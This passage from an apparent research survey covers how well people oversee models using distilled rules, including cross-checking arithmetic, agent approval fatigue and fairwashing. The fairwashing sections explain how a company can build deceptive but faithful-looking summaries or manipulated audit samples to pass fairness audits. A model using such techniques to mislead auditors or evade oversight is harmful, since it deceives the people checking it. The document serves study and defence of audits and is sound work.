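|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The game moves to the next step only when the player clicks a button, so players can think for as long as they like, unlike the soldiers and pilots in the previous section.

In the study, 1,317 participants played an easier version with three rounds and a full staff. Another 1,011 played a harder version, in which the chef left after two rounds and four more rounds followed. The researchers randomly assigned players to four groups. The first group got no tip. The second got the tip with the highest estimated benefit, labeled "optimized" in the table. The third got an "imitation" tip, chosen by how often the optimal policy takes an action, regardless of how much the action matters. The fourth got the tip that earlier players recommended most often. In the harder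 version, the groups were treated differently only after the chef left.

The table gives the average number of steps in the final round, taken from Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

| Group | Tip with full staff | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | None | 23.86 | None | 37.82 |
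| Optimized | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Imitation | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |
| Players' choice | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Best possible | | 20 | | 34 |

The optimized tip did best in both versions. The article reports that tip's full-staff result as 22.5 steps instead of 22.99. It also says the players' own tips were consistently better than no tip, but in the appendix their full-staff tip did slightly worse than no tip.

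The average improvements are modest. The appendix figures show that the optimized tips saved the average player 0.9 steps with a full staff and 0.7 without the chef. Bastani and colleagues had estimated savings of 2.1 and 1.8 steps, but they assumed that everyone would adopt the tip and that the rest of the game would then go well, and neither was true for many players.

The optimized tip had a much larger effect on the share of players who finished in the fewest possible steps. With a full staff, 35% of players with the tip did so, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without the chef, 19% did so, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

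These perfect games account for nearly all of the average improvement in the harder version. If 19% of players took 34 steps and the overall average was 37.14, the other 81% averaged about 37.9, almost the same as players who had no tip. The tip seems to have helped a minority a great deal and the rest hardly at all. Some of that minority might have been better than average without the tip, so the others may have gained a little.

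The results also come from a selected group. Of the 2,025 people who started the easier version, 65% completed it and met the researchers' criteria, as did 51% of the 1,965 who started the harder one. The rest included people who failed an attention check or did not finish the game properly. Less careful or less capable workers might benefit less from a tip.

### Why a correct tip made people slower

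Players who received the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" took longer than those who received no tip, even though it is part of the optimal policy. Plating is the last task for each burger, so the tip applied after most of the important decisions had been made. Without a chef, cooking is the bottleneck. In an optimal game, the server cooks two burgers, which leaves the sous-chef free to plate later. If the sous-chef is still doing most of the cooking, having it plate two burgers probably just takes work away from the server, who plates twice as fast.

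With a full staff, the imitation tip was about chopping, which comes early, but it did not help either. The tip "Chef should never plate" addressed a more serious mistake, because plating one burger keeps the chef busy for six steps.

The optimized tip also led people to other parts of the optimal policy. Players told that the server should cook twice often also had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop only once, though they had not been told to do either. Players given the imitation tip did not, in turn, discover that the server should cook twice. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the optimized tip helped people learn from their own experience.

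Some of this learning may be automatic, because cooking two burgers occupies the server for 24 of the 34 steps in an optimal game and leaves little time for chopping. But players still had to arrange the remaining tasks well, and nearly a fifth of them found a perfect arrangement that almost nobody else found.

### Correct tips that people do not believe

The tip "Server should cook twice" is correct but counterintuitive, because the server is the slowest cook and players had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server away from cooking. When earlier players chose a tip to pass on, 28% voted for having the server cook once and 24% for never letting the server cook. Both tips are wrong, but even the best players most often chose having the server cook once.

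People followed the players' tip more than the optimized one. But players without a tip had the server cook once about as often as those given the players' tip, so that tip mostly matched what people would have done anyway. The share of players following the optimized tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Some wrote afterwards that they had ignored it until they ran into trouble, then tried it and did better. One tried it in the second round, did worse, tried again without success and gave up. Someone who first used a counter-intuitive rule in a real emergency would have no such chance to experiment, which is another reason to practice beforehand.

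Participants in the main study were not told where the tips came from, so distrust of AI does not explain their reluctance to follow them. In a pilot study with 90 people, Bastani and colleagues told some of them that an AI algorithm had chosen the tip. This made no significant difference to how often people followed it, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the research, suggested that payments or social pressure might persuade more people to follow the tip. The 2025 article tests this with 1,496 new players of the harder version of the game. For the first two rounds without the chef, some players received the maximum payment whenever they had the server cook twice. Others read that most of the best players followed the tip, and a third group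 had both the payment and the message. A fourth group began with "server should cook once" as a step toward the correct tip. The table compares each group's final round with that of players who had only the tip.

| Addition to the tip | Change in how many followed it | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | +18% | 0.4 |
| Payment and social message | +13% | 0.01 |
| Social message | +8% | −0.2 |
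| Easier tip first | No meaningful change | Not reported |

People who had followed the tip for money kept following it after the payments stopped, but they finished only slightly sooner. Of the improvements, only the 0.4-step one was statistically significant. Bastani and colleagues think that many players fail to follow the tip partly because they can't fit it into the rest of their plan, and payment doesn't solve that problem. A player who has the server cook twice must still work out who should chop and plate, and when. If an organization trained people to use a distilled rule and measured only how often they followed it, it could therefore record a clear success while their decisions hardly improved.

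## Using a short rule to catch a model's mistakes

Unlike the kitchen players, who made every decision themselves, an overseer judges whether a decision a model has already made is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, on whether knowing the model's rule helps with this. In three of them, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

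### Apartment prices with a visible formula

Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simplest version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet therefore comes to $878,000. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same details of the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so the four groups with a model differed almost only in how the screen presented it.

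After ten practice apartments, participants saw 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced both because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model's predictions were more accurate on average than their own.

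The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula valued it at $1,516,000. People who could see a formula stayed closer to that figure than people who could not. The researchers invented this apartment, so it had no real price, but people without a model gave lower estimates. The other unusual apartment was real. People who could see a formula estimated its price less accurately, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's. People without a model were the most accurate. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, produced similar results.

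In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.4. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who could see the formula corrected the unusual prices about as well as everyone else, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment without a formula to distract them.

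The fourth experiment tested that explanation with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices when they got no warning. The warning led people to correct the model more, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the extra numbers on the screen keep people from noticing that a case is odd. The researchers had also suspected that guessing the model's prediction first gave people too high a starting point. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out that step and people who saw the formula without a warning still corrected the model less.

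An overseer would need some way to know when to expect an unusual case. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect them.

The formula did help the researchers find the flaw. They read it, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and then designed the unusual apartments. They were auditing the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

Another problem is that an overseer who learns a model's rule well may begin to share its mistakes. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula for earlier apartments made first estimates for the next one that were closer to the model's prediction, before they had seen that prediction. They had apparently absorbed the formula.

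Faithful explanations of single decisions may have a similar drawback. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labeled them again after seeing a classifier's answers. Some also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier. When a classifier with 97% accuracy was wrong and the person had been right, people switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with highlights and 6% of the time without them. That classifier made few mistakes, so each figure probably rests on only about 30 such cases, and the researchers call the measure ambiguous. With a classifier that was right 76% of the time, people switched 12% of the time with highlights and 11% without.

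### The arithmetic of cross-checking

A more basic limitation was that the visible formula was the model itself, so anyone who applied it correctly got the model's answer, including any mistake. To catch errors by comparing answers, an overseer needs a rule that sometimes gives a different answer from the model.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A short rule disagrees with the model on 50 decisions, including 10 of the 20 errors. The overseer applies the rule to every case and investigates each disagreement. The table compares an overseer who always applies the rule correctly with one who mistakenly reverses its answer in a random 10% of cases. It also includes a rule that always agrees with the model and a random sample of decisions.

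| Method | Alarms | Real errors found | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied perfectly | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Rule misapplied 10% of the time | 140 | 10 | 130 | 10 |
| Perfectly faithful rule, misapplied 10% of the time | 100 | 2 | 98 | 18 |
| 100 cases chosen at random | 100 | 2 | 98 | 18 |

The overseer's slips cancel five of the 50 true disagreements and turn 95 of the 950 agreements into alarms, which makes 45 + 95 = 140. In general, if the rule disagrees with the model in a share d of cases and the overseer slips in a share s, then:

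share of cases that raise an alarm = d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s

The overseer still finds ten errors, because the slips hide one that the rule would have exposed and, by luck, expose one that it would have missed. But only one alarm in 14 is now real, down from one in five. A slip rate of 10% is realistic, since beginners made errors at about that rate while learning the shortest checkpoint rule. With a slip rate of 3%, there would be 77 alarms.

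An easy remedy is to apply the rule again after every alarm and investigate only if it still disagrees with the model. If the second attempt also has a 10% chance of a slip, independent of the first, the 140 alarms fall to 50, about eight of which are real. This won't help an overseer who has misunderstood one of the questions and repeats the same mistake.

With the perfectly faithful rule, every alarm comes from the overseer misapplying the rule. These slips are equally likely whether the model is right or wrong, so the model is wrong in 2% of the alarms, the same as its error rate across all decisions. The overseer could do equally well by picking 100 cases at random.

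### Why a good copy makes a poor check

A rule can be less accurate than the model and still catch the model's mistakes. In the example, the rule is right 950 times (980 − 40 + 10) and the model 980 times, yet the rule catches half of the model's errors.

Whether the rule and the model make mistakes on different cases matters more. Suppose a second rule is also right 950 times, but its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. It would be right on 95% of the model's 20 errors and wrong on 5% of the other 980 decisions, so it would catch 19 errors instead of ten, with 49 false alarms instead of 40.

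Distillation tends to produce rules that are less useful for catching a model's mistakes, because a distilled rule copies the model's mistakes along with its good decisions. A rule that agrees with the model on 99% of 1,000 decisions can also expose at most ten errors, since it disagrees on only ten. A rule meant for checking the model would be better built from recorded outcomes or expert knowledge, although a rule and a model built from the same flawed records may still share errors.

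A cross-check therefore needs a rule that is accurate in its own right, while an audit, like the loan example in the first section, needs one with high fidelity to the model. This conflict follows from the definitions of fidelity and accuracy, not from an experiment.

A faithful rule can reveal that a model has changed. Suppose someone tampers with a model so that 30 of its 1,000 decisions differ from before. A rule that perfectly matched the original model, applied without error, will differ from the altered model on exactly those 30. A rule that already differed from the original on 50 decisions would show the change much less clearly.

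This catches only new errors, because the rule would reproduce every mistake the original model made. It would also raise an alarm about an update that improved the model. Slips make tampering harder to detect, since an overseer who misapplies the faithful rule 10% of the time would see about 100 alarms before the tampering and 124 after it. A computer could make the comparison without slips by using a saved copy of the original model. A rule that people run by hand would be most useful when they have lost access to that copy or suspect that someone has tampered with the computer too.

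### Finding flaws in a written rule

Even a perfectly faithful rule helps auditors only if they can see what is wrong with it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people and rules for a simulated robot playing capture the flag. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which is related to the formal language behind the planning instructions in the previous section. Each rule limited where the robot could be and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game.

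Checking a rule is difficult because some of the plans it allows may win while others lose. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot must collect a flag and bring it home. The rule requires it to be at the flag at some time in steps 1 to 15 and at home at some time in steps 10 to 30. A robot that reaches the flag at step 8 and home at step 20 obeys the rule and wins. A robot that waits at home until step 10, reaches the flag at step 15 and stays there also obeys the rule, but it loses. Someone who stops checking after finding the winning plan will approve a faulty rule.

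Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. For each rule, they judged whether it guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or was impossible for any plan to obey. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules did guarantee a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text.

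People mostly made the more dangerous mistake of judging a rule sound when it allowed the robot to lose. They misjudged such rules more often than not, but were usually right about sound rules. The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but scores varied widely.

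People seem to do better when they judge only one behavior at a time. In *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), participants decided whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a rule. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the results and found that these participants were right more often than the people in the robot study. The participants also had more training and only two possible answers, so the two results are not directly comparable. But even researchers who worked with such rules made errors similar to those of students.

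A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also titled *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help. The robot now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent, and the 55 participants answered only whether the rule guaranteed a win. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before approving a rule, or one losing route before rejecting it. The program also showed one of these groups whether each route obeyed the rule.

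| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Drawing routes took about twice as long for no clear benefit. When a rule was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They apparently understood the rule well enough to find winning routes but had not found a losing one.

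One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rule would prevent it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases where the rule lets the robot get caught, or having a program find them. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants judged rules of 17 to 49 symbols, so a rule can be short enough to fit on an index card and still have a flaw that most readers miss.

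### Learning where a model fails

An overseer who has a simple description of when a model is wrong may not need to know how it decides. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied whether people could learn such a description from experience. Participants watched objects on a simulated assembly line while an AI system called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

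Participants couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, they realized that color didn't matter and made the best choice from then on.

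People earned more when Marvin's errors followed one simple pattern, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Patterns with exceptions were also harder to learn. The researchers hired only 25 people for each version. They also removed the lowest-scoring quarter, so ordinary users might learn more slowly. Participants found out after every round whether they had chosen well, but an overseer may wait months to find out, or never find out.

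Bansal and colleagues argue that developers choosing between models should consider how easily people can learn when each model errs. By this reasoning, a model that makes 25 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, all on small circles, could be safer to supervise than one that makes 20 with no visible pattern, because the overseer could send every small circle for a second opinion.

Developers who already know a model's pattern of errors can also tell people about it directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) gave people short statements about how well a model performed on particular kinds of cases, which improved the joint results of people and AI in three experiments. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could supply a better answer once they knew the model was wrong. A card that reads "often wrong about small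 circles" is shorter than most distilled rules and shows the overseer where to look. But someone must find the errors before writing the card, and it won't help with new ones. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people who work with the system.

### Checking advice with a clock running

None of these experiments put people under serious time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) did, with a task close to cross-checking. Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens by applying written rules and comparing the result with an AI system's recommendation. Each alien had its own list of rules, and the best medicine was the one that accounted for the most symptoms.

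In one example, the alien has brain fog and a migraine and is thirsty, bloated and vomiting. One rule says that brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Another assigns tranquilizers to an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Tranquilizers therefore account for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins are also acceptable but account for only three.

The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half credit for inferior medicines, its score is 70%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw the recommendation at once, while others had to give their own answer first and could then change it. The recommendation always came with a short reason. People under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each alien but could continue after it ran out.

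The last two columns of the table give over-reliance, the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the person's final answer.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Time, no timer | Time, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 s | 44 s | | |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

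With a timer, people who saw the advice first were faster but accepted significantly more bad recommendations. The order made no significant difference without a timer. These figures may overstate how often people copied the advice, since some would have chosen the same inferior medicine on their own.

Out of 100 aliens, 40 would come with a bad recommendation. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first would accept about 24 of these, and people who answered before seeing it would accept about 18. Answering first would avoid about six of these mistakes but take 14 more seconds per alien, or about 23 minutes for all 100. The final scores were nearly equal, partly because rejecting bad advice does not guarantee finding the best medicine. If mistakes do little harm, it is better to see the advice first because that is faster. An overseer whose main job is to prevent rare, serious errors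 has more reason to apply the rule before looking at the model's answer.

People also differed in how much they relied on the advice, and those who relied on it heavily in the first half of the session tended to in the second half too. For the half of participants who relied on it most, answering first seemed to help with difficult cases, raising their score under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The other half did about equally well either way.

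People may apply a rule poorly under time pressure. Without advice, participants scored only 51% with the timer running, even though they had passed a practice test and the rules were correct and stayed on the screen. The example plan has eight lines, some of which depend on the results of others, so it is much harder to apply than the checkpoint tree.

Hurrying may also become a habit. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off in five-minute blocks. People who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was switched off.

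### Agents that work faster than people can check

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, so it may take its next action before anyone has checked the last one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on this problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that current agents are badly designed for oversight. Users must follow the agent's plans, reasoning and use of software tools, which appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Many agents also ask for permission so often that users approve requests without paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

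People respond by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. A plan is a kind of short summary, and checking it catches only mistakes that appear in it.

Even with a short rule, a person can still be too slow to check every action. If an agent takes one action per second and an overseer needs ten seconds to apply a three-question rule, the overseer can check only a tenth of the actions. A computer could apply the rule to every action and pass on only those where the rule and the agent differed. But if they differed on 5% of actions, as in the cross-checking example, the overseer would receive 180 alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. The rule would have to raise far fewer false alarms, or the agent would have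 to pause before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses at important moments, rotating overseers before they tire, and training them to recognize fatigue. They also warn that people lose the skills they need for oversight when automation does most of the work. Applying a rule by hand to a random sample of an agent's actions might keep overseers in practice, and the sample could be small enough to check without hurrying.

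## When a faithful summary hides what the model does

In the capture-the-flag study, people often missed a flaw in the rule they were reading. A rule distilled from a model may also omit the model's flaw, and then even a careful reader can't find it there. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built such rules for a bail model and tested whether law students would approve the model after reading them.

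### A bail model that most readers would deploy

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates. Using the records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. It was right 83.3% of the time. One of its rules classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky.

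The model was a set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and find out whether they trusted it. The others saw one of three summaries, each made by an algorithm that searched for short rules matching the model's answers. The summaries differed in which features their rules were allowed to mention. For the third, the algorithm discarded every rule that mentioned race or gender and favored rules that mentioned jail terms and missed court dates.

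| What participants saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

This stage had 41 students, about ten per group, so one person's answer changes a percentage by about ten points. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still far too wide to be chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people, so it is uncertain whether adding the welcome features helped. Leaving out race and gender clearly helped, and participants' written reasons also focused on those two features. Participants had no time limit, and the researchers had warned them that the summaries showed correlations, not causes.

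The remaining six students could question the model through interactive software, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one would deploy it. This is encouraging, but users have to suspect that a feature matters before they think to ask about it. The test also included no acceptable model. Students who would reject any model whose summary mentioned race would have given the same answers, so the result does not show that questioning helps people tell good models from bad ones.

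### Why perfect fidelity is not enough

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a summary can agree with a model in every case and still mislead. Their example has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. People want the model to use x₁ and would object if it used x₂.

- The model answers 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
- The summary answers 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The summary and the model always give the same answer, so fidelity is 100%. Someone who reads the summary will approve a model that relies entirely on the forbidden feature.

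Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so a second theorem covers more general cases. It calls a model or summary acceptable if it includes the features people want and leaves out the ones they forbid. For an unacceptable model, an acceptable summary that readers would consider faithful enough exists whenever:

d + 2r + a ≤ t

- d is the share of cases in which the best unrestricted summary disagrees with the model.
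- r is the share in which the best acceptable model disagrees with the original one.
- a is the extra disagreement that arises when a summary of that acceptable model must be acceptable too.
- t is the largest share of disagreements that readers will tolerate.

If d, r and a are each 1%, the left side is 4%, so readers who accept 95% fidelity can be misled. The value of r is small when the permitted features reveal the forbidden one, as a zip code can reveal race.

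Even when a summary and a model give the same answers, it matters which features they use, because their answers can diverge once the correlation between the features weakens. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) makes this point with the same two-feature example. If a new case has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the summary gives 1 and the model gives 0. When both features follow bell curves centered on zero and their correlation is ρ, the summary's fidelity is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. It falls from 100% at a correlation of 1 to 86% at 0.9, 67% at 0.5, and 50%, the same as chance, when the features are independent.

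The same problem can make a model look worse than it is. The news organization ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) replies that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

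Recent work finds the same gap in larger models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models from four families on four classification tasks and found that models with similar predictions could differ sharply in which parts of the input caused those predictions. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested models that could take a misleading shortcut and concluded that high fidelity alone does not show that a model relies on the intended evidence.

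### Fairwashing

A company that expects an audit could produce a misleading summary on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name and showed how to automate it. Their program, LaundryML, looks for lists of rules with a low value of:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. A higher β favors rules that look fair over rules that match the model, and a higher λ favors shorter lists. The program produces many candidate lists, and the company can pick the most convenient one.

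One model predicted incomes from US census records, with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the model 90.8% of the time but had an unfairness of 0.058. For a model that predicted reoffending, the list had an unfairness of 0.080, compared with the model's 0.17, but agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, which might make an auditor suspicious.

A rule can hide a model's unfairness and still match nearly all of its decisions. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of ten percentage points. If a rule refuses 25 of those men and approves 25 more women, both groups have a 55% approval rate, yet the rule agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 people, a fidelity of 95%. Hiding the gap takes even fewer changes when one group is small. If only 100 of the 1,000 people are women, changing the decisions for ten of them closes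 a ten-point gap and leaves fidelity at 99%.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested how often the technique works. They found a formula less than half as unfair as the model for every combination of four datasets, several kinds of model and several measures of fairness. Fidelity was above 92% for the income data, 96% for a bank's marketing data, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit-card default. The credit-card models were already barely unfair, so halving their unfairness concealed little. The formulas matched the models about as well on people whose data had not been used to build them, so an auditor can't expose the deception just by measuring fidelity on new people.

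*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes two proposed ways to detect fairwashing in a summary. The first, which Aïvodji and colleagues tested in 2021, calculates the range of unfairness among all rules that match the model equally well. A wide range shows that a company could have chosen a flattering rule, but doesn't prove that it did. The second compares the summary's fidelity between groups.

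*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) develops the second approach into a test called FRAUD-Detect. The test compares types of disagreement, because overall fidelity can be the same in both groups. In the example with 500 men and 500 women, the rule agrees with the model on 95% of each group. But among the people the model approves, the rule approves only 92% of the men and all of the women. Among those the model refuses, it approves 10% of the women and none of the men. FRAUD-Detect combines such differences into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

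The threshold can't be zero, because an honest summary can also make a model look fairer. Suppose a rule approves 90% of the people the model approves and 10% of those it refuses, in both groups. A 20-point gap in the model's decisions then becomes 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points in the rule's. But a threshold that is too high lets a company hide the gap. For one model that predicts reoffending, with a gap of 21.4 points, a company that knew about the test could produce a summary with no gap and stay under a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, half the model's actual gap.

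Both methods need the model's decisions, and an auditor who has those can calculate the model's gap directly. That calculation measures the unfairness without relying on a summary, though it does not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

### Audits that a company can manipulate

A direct calculation can also mislead if the company chooses the cases. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) measured fairness as the lower group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the higher group's. Regulators often require this ratio to be at least 0.8. The researchers built samples that looked fairer than the full data and checked whether seven statistical tests could detect that the samples were unrepresentative.

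For census income data with a true ratio of 0.30, the best undetected sample reached 0.54 when it contained 10% of the records and 0.42 when it contained 20%. The larger sample allowed a smaller increase, and neither sample would have passed the audit. But for data on bank-account fraud, the ratio could rise undetected from 0.35 to 1 with the 10% sample and to 0.80 with the 20% sample. Only about 1% of people in those data had the outcome the model predicted, so changing a few records had a large effect.

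A company could also change the model's answers when it recognizes an auditor's questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that auditors must not rely on public datasets to catch this, because the company can use the same data to prepare convincing answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) compares the answers with an independent source. In tests on the census data, this caught the manipulation in 80% of audits where the company changed answers at random, but in only 57% where it shifted the model's scores.

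*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists further defenses, such as hiding the audit questions among many other queries and replacing questions with cryptographic proofs that a model is fair. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested AXE, a quality measure for explanations that rank features by importance, on a known fairwashing attack. AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the misleading ones. It would need adapting before it could be used to evaluate a checklist or a tree.

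A developer can manipulate the measured fidelity of a distilled rule in the same ways. An auditor should therefore choose the test cases, and the developer shouldn't know in advance which they are.

### Ten severe errors in 10,000 decisions

A summary can hide a dangerous failure even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a hospital model approves or blocks drug orders. In 10,000 decisions, its only severe errors are ten overdoses it approves for newborns whose weight a nurse entered in pounds instead of kilograms. Tree A, a decision tree that summarizes the model, has no question about newborns. It blocks these ten orders and agrees with the model on the other 9,990, so its fidelity is 99.9%. But someone who reads it won't learn that the model approves these overdoses.

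Tree A would be a better fallback than the model because it blocks the overdoses. A person running it alongside the model could also expose them, but someone who makes a mistake in 1% of cases would raise about 100 false alarms, compared with ten real overdoses, by the cross-checking arithmetic in the previous section.

An auditor with a computer can more easily list every recorded case where the tree and the model disagree. Here the list would contain exactly the ten overdoses. This works only if those cases include the unusual situation. If the situation arises once in 1,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no examples of it, and the auditor needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of at least one.

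Another option is to choose the tree differently. Suppose tree B has the same number of questions but uses one of them to identify newborns with a weight in pounds. It reproduces all ten errors, but because it has one question fewer for everything else, it disagrees with the model on 200 ordinary orders. To reflect the harm a mistake could do, a researcher can give each case a weight:

harm-weighted fidelity = (total weight of cases where rule and model agree) / (total weight of all cases)

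| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements on ordinary orders | 0 | 200 |
| Disagreements on the ten overdoses | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary fidelity | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Fidelity if each overdose has a weight of 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.0% |

If an ordinary order has a weight of 1, tree B is better whenever an overdose has a weight above 20, since 10 × 20 = 200. The exact weight is not important here.

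But anyone who could give extra weight to those ten orders would already have found the errors. A researcher could instead give a high weight to every order for a newborn, knowing only that mistakes with newborns are dangerous. If there are 100 such orders, including the ten overdoses, and each has a weight of 1,000, tree A scores 90.9% and tree B 99.8%. Tree B still scores higher, even though the researcher didn't know the model was making mistakes. This works only if someone knows which situations are dangerous and the records include examples of the failure. VIPER, the reward-weighted method from the section on controllers, gets its weights from the teacher's estimates of future reward, which could be wrong in the same situations where the teacher fails.

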